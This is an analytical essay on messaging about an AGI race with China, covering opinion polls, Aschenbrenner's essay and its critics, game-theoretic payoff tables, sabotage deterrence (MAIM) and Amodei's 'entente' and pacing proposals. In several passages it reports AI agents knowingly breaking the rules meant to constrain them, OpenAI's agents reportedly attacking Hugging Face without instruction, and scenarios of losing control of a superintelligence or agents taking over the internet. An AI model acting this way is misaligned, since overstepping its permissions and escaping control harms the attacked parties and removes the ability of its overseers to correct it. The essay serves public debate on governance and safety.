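A politician can find a poll to support either racing or restraint. In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI, and 37 percent rated it 10 out of 10, while 72 percent rated it at least 6 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). The percentages were almost the same when RAND asked how concerned they would be if China led. RAND concluded that the public shared the White House's view of AI as a race that the United States must win.

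A year later the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans favored it than opposed it.

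In 2024, TIME had already reported that large majorities of voters in both parties were skeptical of racing China without rules at home. In March 2025, around the time of RAND's survey, Change Research found majority support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Most voters it polled also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

The polls mostly disagree because their questions differed. RAND asked how much people valued leading without mentioning anything they would have to give up for it, and people call almost any good thing important under those conditions. Change Research asked about leadership with a tradeoff attached, and a majority would not accept it. The same voter can hold both views, just as many of Zhang and Dafoe's participants wanted both military investment and cooperation.

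The forced choice has weaknesses too. The only risk it mentioned was that the United States might lose its lead, and many Americans do not think it has one. In June 2026 Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 percent of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead gives up little by choosing safety. The answer might have been different if the question had described a Chinese AI weapon instead of a lost lead, since the Gallup poll found that a foreign weapon changed people's minds.

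Voters who choose stricter rules may want age limits on chatbots or protection for their data. They are not asking for an agreement with China or for companies to stop developing AGI. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a March poll with a result similar to Change Research's, but the poll was commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members want rules that protect their work from AI companies.

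Pew found less enthusiasm for leading than RAND had, though the two used different scales and so cannot show a trend.

| Pew, June 2026 | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 34% | 35% | 29% |
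| Aged 18 to 29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |

Republicans and older people are therefore more receptive to a strategic-prize message. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications thought American leadership was more important but were no more worried about China leading. It inferred that the worry came from people's general view of China, not from anything about AI. If that is right, explaining AI better to the public will not necessarily make people less afraid of China.

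### Whether officials listen

These survey results matter to governments only if public opinion affects what they do. The political scientists Lauren Sukin, Michal Smetana, Stephen Herzog and Marek Vranka tested this for a much graver decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarizes the experiment. The participants were 103 members of the British parliament and 826 government employees in policy roles, 406 of them British and 420 American.

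The researchers asked respondents to imagine being national security adviser to the president or prime minister. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of American or British troops with missiles and chemical weapons. Of the respondents whose answers appear in the table, half read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and half that 81 percent opposed it. In another scenario, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons against Indian forces, and the researchers varied the reported Indian public opinion in the same way.

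| | Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran: public opposed | Public in favor | Thought an Indian nuclear strike likely: Indian public opposed | Indian public in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% | 61% | 82% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% | 58% | 83% |
| Members of parliament | 19% | 35% | 64% | 77% |

Public support raised willingness to use nuclear weapons against Iran by 16 to 23 percentage points, though the result for members of parliament narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). In a third scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the effect was about half as large and was significant only among British government employees. Officials seem to pay less attention to the public when they think security leaves them little choice. A government that believes its rival is about to build AGI may also think it has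 little choice.

The experiment probably overstates the influence of ordinary polls. Real surveys on AI and China do not split four to one, and different questions produce different majorities, so an adviser can cite whichever supports her view. The government employees were recruited through an online site, and few are likely to have advised a president. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan 2025) argues that the public's views on nuclear weapons differ from those of national security officials partly because most people know little about them and seldom think about them. The same is likely true of AGI, and that would make public opinion easier to change with a short article and easier for officials to dismiss.

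American policy has not followed the polls that favor safety. The White House published its plan for winning the race in July 2025, four months after Change Research found majority support for stricter rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, of the approaches they compared, the American one, which emphasizes innovation and leaves decisions to the market, matched public preferences least, including those of Americans.

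The answers about India suggest another way public opinion could matter. In all three groups, participants thought a foreign government was more likely to use nuclear weapons if its own people wanted it to. If Chinese officials judge the United States the same way, American polls will affect how much they trust an American offer of restraint. They would conclude from RAND's figures that Americans want to win, but from Change Research's that most voters would accept losing the lead.

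## The 2024 essay that urged America to win AGI, and the replies that no one can

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about where AI was heading and what the United States should do about it. It is the fullest statement of the strategic-prize message. Its most careful critics accept most of its premises, at least for the sake of argument, including that AGI may be near and that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest. They still conclude that trying to win would be a mistake.

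### The case for winning

Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027, but he cared more about what would follow. Companies could run hundreds of millions of copies of a system able to do AI research. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that these copies could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would speed up weapons research in the same way.

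The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even let the leading country disarm a nuclear power by locating its submarines and using swarms of tiny drones to sabotage its missiles.

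He did not think the American lead was safe. China could already make adequate chips, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. It could also steal what it lacked. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his warning that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He admitted he did not know what Chinese leaders intended, but he argued that a Chinese victory might be permanent, because a dictator whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would never have to fear a coup or a revolt.

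The essay therefore urged the government to tighten security at the laboratories, keep the largest data centers out of dictatorships, and bring AI companies closer to the military. It predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers, reduced the message to one line. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, he told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). Most newspaper readers would have seen the word "war" but not the letter behind the advertisement, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*. The letter never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In it, Scale AI asks for cheap energy, light regulation, standards for testing advanced models, and more government spending on AI. The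 company also complains that the government puts about 90 percent of its AI money into algorithms, whereas leading technology companies put about 30 percent into data, which was Scale's own business.

### What makes the message persuasive

Governments already worry about rivals' military strength, so the prize message does not depend on a new kind of fear. They can also act on it alone. Building a data center takes land, chips and electricity, but not the rival's consent or the means of verification that a treaty needs. Racing therefore has high perceived efficacy.

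Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to work out the importance of AGI from public signs, such as the automation of programming and the soaring value of AI companies. An American government that had avoided the subject for fear of starting a race would then be unprepared. Critics who agree that AGI would be decisive cannot answer this argument just by calling race talk irresponsible.

His argument against relying on a safety treaty, a hope he called "fanciful", is also stronger than it first appears. He reasoned that two governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. He contrasted this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more. A country that secretly restarted work on superintelligence might gain a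 permanent lead.

He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it offer China a deal. China would accept American safety rules in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. His model was the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States negotiated that system with the Soviet Union, which by then had a huge nuclear arsenal. In 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, it made an offer and Stalin continued work on a Soviet bomb.

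### Turning the premises around

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two of the beliefs behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. From these beliefs they derive three dangers, all of which a country would have to survive to win.

The first is war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have good reason to stop it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this and find a problem with each. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide the project, but data centers of the necessary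 size would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If Chinese spies can copy the work, the American lead disappears, but keeping them out gives China more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control, which grows with the advantage a country seeks. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. And for one country to gain a decisive lead, its AI would probably have to improve too quickly for others to catch up, which would leave its engineers little time to learn how to control each new version.

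The third danger is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress and the courts as over China. This point responds directly to Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to win mainly to protect democracy. He hoped the American constitutional tradition would restrain whoever held such power, but did not explain how it could once they no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

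Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also warn of war and loss of control. They add that the United States might lose the race, a risk that slogans about winning leave out. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war. It is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and cyberattacks might not stop the research. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

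Rendall and colleagues also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without being attacked, and could then intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that a victorious American government would want strict safety rules. They reply that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

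### Testing a payoff table

*Against racing to AGI*, published in July 2025, makes its case through a series of payoff tables. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote it, also wrote the October 2026 paper with a third author, so the two works are not independent. They first reduce the value of racing, but this is not enough to make restraint the better choice, because in the resulting table a state facing a restrained rival gets 3 whether it races or holds back, and a state facing a racing rival still does better by racing.

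Their final table raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce several risks, including war. Each cell gives the first state's payoff, then its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| First state races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. If r is the probability that the rival races, holding back is worth 5(1 − r) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − r) + r. Holding back is better whenever r is below two-thirds, so on these numbers a government should hold back even if it thinks its rival is somewhat more likely than not to race.

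That conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 5. At 4, restraint is the better choice only if the rival's chance of racing is below one-half, and at 3.5, only if it is below one-third. At 3, restraint is never the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, which stays the same for any value above 3. But a government has to decide how much trust is enough, and it cannot work that out from the order alone. A value above 3 also assumes that cooperation would work, which Aschenbrenner denied. The table illustrates their argument clearly but adds no evidence for it.

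Katzke and Futerman use more optimistic numbers. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Neither paper shows whether one in nine or one in three is closer to the truth.

The table may also understate the case for restraint. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If the risk of extinction lowered the value of a mutual race to −1, below the 0 for being dominated, a state should hold back whatever its rival did.

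Their best point is that racing can provoke a rival to race too, and it can be made without a table. In 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still doubted that China was racing to superintelligence. If they are right, America would be racing against a rival that has not yet started to race, and might provoke it to start.

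### For humanity or for the nation

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition that citizens of any country can endorse. But it gives a minister no answer to the question Truman asked about the hydrogen bomb, which was whether the other side could build it.

The academic replies deliberately appeal to national self-interest, so an official can accept them without caring about humanity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want to show that racing is a bad choice even for a government that cares only about its own country. Matthew Meselson argued similarly in 1969 that cheap biological weapons would mostly help America's poorer enemies.

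An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how the two appeals can lead to different decisions. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China would either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States, and a government that cares only about national survival considers these outcomes equally bad. Such a government would build superintelligence, because it sees a 10 percent risk of disaster from building and a 20 percent risk from stopping.

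For humanity, stopping is much safer. If Chinese engineers were as likely to lose control as American ones, the chance of losing control would be 2 percent if the United States stopped and 10 percent if it went ahead. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the risk that the first atomic explosion might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, though few governments would say the same about a rival.

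Verification could make the two answers the same. In this example, the selfish government should also stop if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent. An appeal to self-interest can support restraint, but only if the writer can show that the rival is likely to stop too. An appeal to humanity depends less on showing this, though following it would expose the government's own country to greater risk.

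### Deterrence by sabotage

Less than two months after his advertisement, Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argued instead that states should not race for superintelligence, because their rivals would not let them finish.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would first sabotage the project secretly, then use open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centers. If every government expected this, none would make such a bid. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials who fear falling behind might otherwise accept a "double-digit risk of losing control".

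MAIM is based on the view that AGI is both a prize and a danger, but it does not depend on goodwill. Katzke and Futerman had treated the threat of attack as a reason not to race, and thought it might be enough to enforce a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes that threat the main policy, which could suit two governments that distrust each other too much to sign any agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but see several problems with it. As AI companies improve their defenses, secret sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving only missiles. A government could also misjudge what is inside a building and bomb the wrong one. Researchers can keep improving algorithms without large data centers, so the threat would slow progress without ending it. MAIM also works only if the important governments already believe in it. A leader who thinks superintelligence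 is science fiction will not expect anyone to start a war over it, so the threat may not deter them.

### Control, leads and inspections

Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about how likely loss of control is, how long a lead would last, and whether states could verify compliance with an agreement.

The essay and its replies are closer on loss of control than their conclusions suggest. Aschenbrenner considered the problem solvable but wrote that failure "could easily be catastrophic", especially if AI progress suddenly sped up. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also point to systems that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them, citing, among other sources, reports on a 2026 hacking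 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks the essay's forecasts, concludes that research on deceptive AI has weakened the essay's case for optimism about safety. This evidence makes it harder to assume that developers will control their systems by default, but it does not show whether they would lose control of a superintelligence, which may behave differently and which nobody can yet test.

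Evidence from 2024 and early 2025 suggests that leads do not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Those figures describe much older models, and a small gap on tests can hide a larger one in research ability. Theft could also shrink a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can keep out the most capable government spies. Aschenbrenner would say this proves his point about security. He could also reply that once AI does most of the research, a lead of a few months could grow too large for anyone to close. Past gaps between companies that relied on human researchers cannot rule that out.

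Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that being first may not be enough. A country whose AI had reached level 30 on an imaginary scale might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 28.

On verification, Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing other military secrets. This is easiest when a weapon is clearly different from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on the weapon. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites could see. They also think inspections would not need to be close to perfect, because states would lose so much from a race.

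The argument about data centers is weaker than it looks. Satellite images can show a building, but not whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspections are therefore likely to work best early, while developers still need very large data centers. Imperfect inspections are also enough only if cheating would be a mistake anyway. If Aschenbrenner is right that a secret project could win everything safely within months, other states would have to detect it almost immediately.

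Some cooperation does not need inspections. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for keeping AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

### What Washington took from the message

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe Aschenbrenner's essay as reportedly influential in American policy circles. Its language resembles that of later proposals, including the recommendation that Congress fund a Manhattan Project for AGI and the White House plan for "Winning the Race". But American officials had been worried about Chinese technology for years, so the resemblance does not prove that the essay changed their minds. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman thought that calls for a race to superintelligence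 had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy.

The US government later adopted the language of racing more readily than the sacrifices Aschenbrenner had asked for. He called the limits on selling advanced chips to China "a huge deal" and wanted the United States to go further. It has since loosened those limits several times and allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, according to Rendall and colleagues. Dubach likewise finds that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

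Talk of a race also became an argument against regulation at home. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it did not become law. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that companies and politicians use the race to justify removing safety rules. Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead partly so that the country could slow down at critical moments, which the slogan about winning leaves out.

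## "Lead in order to make it safe": messages that join danger with democratic advantage

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies closest to AGI, have made their own versions of Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead would leave time for caution. They argue that AGI is dangerous but somebody will build it soon, and that a careful democratic leader, unlike a dictatorship or a careless company, would use its lead to slow down at the critical point. They conclude that democracies should widen their lead now and bargain with rivals from strength.

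### From Altman's article to the "entente"

In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would spread AI and its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use AI to keep and extend their power. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centers and power plants, clearer rules on exports, and international safety norms, which he said would require talking to China. He warned mostly about what those governments would do with AI, so the article was closer to a strategic-prize message than to the extinction warning he had signed a year earlier.

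Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this strategy an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only for a time. The coalition would develop AI quickly, secure its supply of chips, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its opponents would do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei uses "powerful AI" rather than "AGI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

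Amodei's writings of January 2025 emphasized the lead itself more. In the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the incoming administration that it could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Amodei responded with an essay calling export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" (quoted in ChinaTalk). He argued that without millions of chips China would fall behind, at least temporarily, and that a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. A country trying to make its lead permanent has little reason to slow down.

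Amodei made the full argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he described chip controls as a way to give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish ahead of the autocracies. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that the present task was mostly "to avoid squandering our advantage".

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to start slowing AI development, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that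 democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He still expected pacing to work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

### A danger that a security official can act on

*The Adolescence of Technology* asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a new country appears. Its 50 million inhabitants are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and work ten times as fast as everyone else. They might be hostile, obey anyone, including terrorists, or belong to a dictator who wants to dominate the world. Amodei writes that a competent official would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century.

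This framing explains the danger cleverly, because an official who has never thought about machine learning already knows how to think about a hostile country. It also comes with a remedy, export controls, which a government can impose without China's consent, so the warning has the same high perceived efficacy as the case for racing.

Anthropic has stressed that remedy when speaking to governments. Its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025 listed the need for democracies to lead before it listed AI's security risks. Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that if senators remembered one point from the hearing, it should be about access to advanced AI chips.

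The comparison with a country has a drawback, though, because fifty million geniuses would be dangerous if they had their own goals but valuable if they obeyed. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at hacking, had shown that AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence". An official could read that as a reason to be cautious or to get more of them.

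Amodei also has a good argument about timing. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the most useful months for safety research come just before the critical point, and a developer with a long lead can set those months aside more easily than one with competitors close behind.

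### What a twelve-month lead buys

Suppose a leading country will reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and its rival in 36. The leader plans to stop at that point for six months of safety work. If neither country changes its pace, the leader finishes the work with six months to spare. The table shows how this margin changes under other assumptions. A minus sign means that somebody else passes the danger point before the leader finishes its safety work.

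| What happens | Lead at the danger point, in months | Left after safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries keep their present pace | 12 | 6 |
| Chip controls slow the rival by 10% from now on | 16 | 10 |
| The rival speeds up by 20% from now on | 6 | 0 |
| Both speed up by 20% from now on | 10 | 4 |
| The rival steals the leader's model at the danger point | 0 | −6 |
| A second company in the leading country is two months behind and does not stop | 2 | −4 |

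Chip controls help a great deal if they work. Slowing the rival by even a tenth adds four months to the lead. But a small reaction by the rival can cancel the benefit. The rival must double its speed to catch up within six months if it responds only when the leader stops, but an increase of 20 percent is enough if it starts today. An early public call to widen the lead is therefore riskier than a later one, because it gives the rival more time to respond.

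When both countries speed up equally, neither gains on the other, but the lead in time still shrinks from 12 months to 10 because each covers the same distance faster. The leader also reaches the danger point four months sooner and the rival six months sooner, and the safety work may not speed up to match.

A lead over China is also of little use to an American company if another American company is right behind it, so Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on common limits. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's help.

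The one- or two-year pause he hopes for would use up or exceed the twelve-month lead. A pause of that length requires a much longer lead or a rival that also slows down. Chip controls may not provide the longer lead. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in AI's abilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed. A rival can steal or rediscover algorithms, but it still needs chips to do the research, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for that.

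Measuring a lead only in months oversimplifies it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long. A country could have the best model and still lag in factories, energy or engineers.

Building AGI first makes the world safer only if the leader also reduces the danger from its rival. Suppose a careful leader has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival has a 20 percent chance. If only the rival builds AGI, the risk is 20 percent. If the leader goes first and the rival then builds its own system just as carelessly, the combined risk rises to 24 percent, assuming the two risks are independent. If the rival instead adopts the leader's safety methods and lowers its own risk to 5 percent, the total falls to about 10 percent. If it doesn't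 adopt them, the leader has to stop the rival or protect everyone from its system. The entente therefore needs the bargain, or the military superiority, as much as it needs the extra months.

### Tegmark's reply

The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei in October 2024 with the essay *The Hopium Wars*. Tegmark wrote that the entente strategy was "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", whatever one's ethical views. His main reason was that the strategy depends on controlling AGI, and he thought researchers were closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. In his view, a coalition of democracies that built AGI first would lose control to it, and defeating a rival would not help them.

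Tegmark proposed that each government forbid its own companies to build AGI they cannot control, just as it keeps unsafe drugs and aircraft off the market. Companies could keep building "tool AI", systems that do useful tasks and remain under human control. Washington and Beijing would each have a selfish reason to adopt such rules, and then a common interest in making other countries follow. Tegmark has since described a split among people who worry about AI. One camp, he says, wants to "race to superintelligence safely", and typically argues that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for its own side to build it.

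Amodei disagrees about how hard the problem is. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls loss of control "a real risk with a measurable probability" but says theory does not show that it is inevitable or even probable. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training, and he thinks this makes them less likely to pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the view that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He says the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

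If care does improve the odds, extra time is valuable, and so is a lead. But Amodei does not say that developers can already control powerful AI, and he warned in September that recursive self-improvement could advance faster than their ability to control it. He and Tegmark therefore differ mostly about whether a year or two of work would be enough. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and the six months in the table could be far too short.

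A leader that means to slow down at the critical point has to recognize it, and even companies that want to slow down have not yet agreed on how to tell when they should. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set limits in advance, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. No company would cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he sees drawbacks in relying on loss alone, because it leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

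### What the rival and the public hear

China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Three Chinese researchers told the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

The entente needs one lead for several purposes. A country can use its lead to proceed cautiously, keep it for military superiority, or trade it for an agreement, but it cannot use the same months for all three. A rival cannot know which the leader will choose, so it would be prudent to prepare for the worst.

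One reply is to say openly that the United States would trade away its lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that slows both countries. Washington would still be bargaining from strength, but it would have to give up the prospect of permanent advantage that Amodei raised in his January 2025 essay.

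Protecting a lead also makes it harder to prove restraint. Amodei calls outside evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That is reasonable for a company that wants to stay ahead, but a Chinese official reading the published version would have to take METR's conclusions on trust.

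At home, critics worry that listeners will remember the race and forget the caution, and some do. A writer for The Decoder summed up Amodei's June essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing", though the essay also defended public concern about AI's risks. The American government's behavior fits this pattern less easily, because it dropped the caution but also loosened chip controls, the expensive part of the competitive message.

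Neither example measures what an audience retains. Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment cannot show this either, because different groups received the argument for staying ahead and the warning about accidents. Researchers could test it directly by giving some people both arguments in one article, then asking them a week later what they remembered and which policies they supported. Testing congressional staff this way would be even more useful.

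### The company that warns and wins

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Anthropic would also benefit from some of the policies he recommends. Limits on China's chips hold back Chinese developers, whose free models compete with Anthropic's. This financial interest gives officials a reason to look at what the company has done, but it does not make Amodei's argument wrong. Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, also responded favorably to the pacing plan.

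Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first Claude model for about six months to avoid starting a race. By waiting, it gave up a chance to be first. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group led by the Center for AI Safety accused the company of hypocrisy. Amodei had signed the Center's one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* charges Anthropic with racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI might escape human control and put too much power in a few hands. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*,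 reported that the organizers pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They included Tegmark and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, but also Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. The signatories do not agree on what should happen instead. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record.

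The dropped commitment is the most damaging part of the charge, because the case for letting a careful developer lead depends on its willingness to stop. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the hybrid argument never required a leader to pause alone while careless competitors caught up. But then outsiders need some other sign that Anthropic will slow down when necessary.

Twelve days later Amodei published the second part of his pacing essay, which addresses the charge that Anthropic is racing. He wrote that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", so that competitors adopt them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often then become interested in the practice.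 He also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take precautions, and supports tighter chip controls. He objects that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. That is a serious problem for the argument that Anthropic has to lead, since a recruit can praise Anthropic's safety practices whether or not it has the best model.

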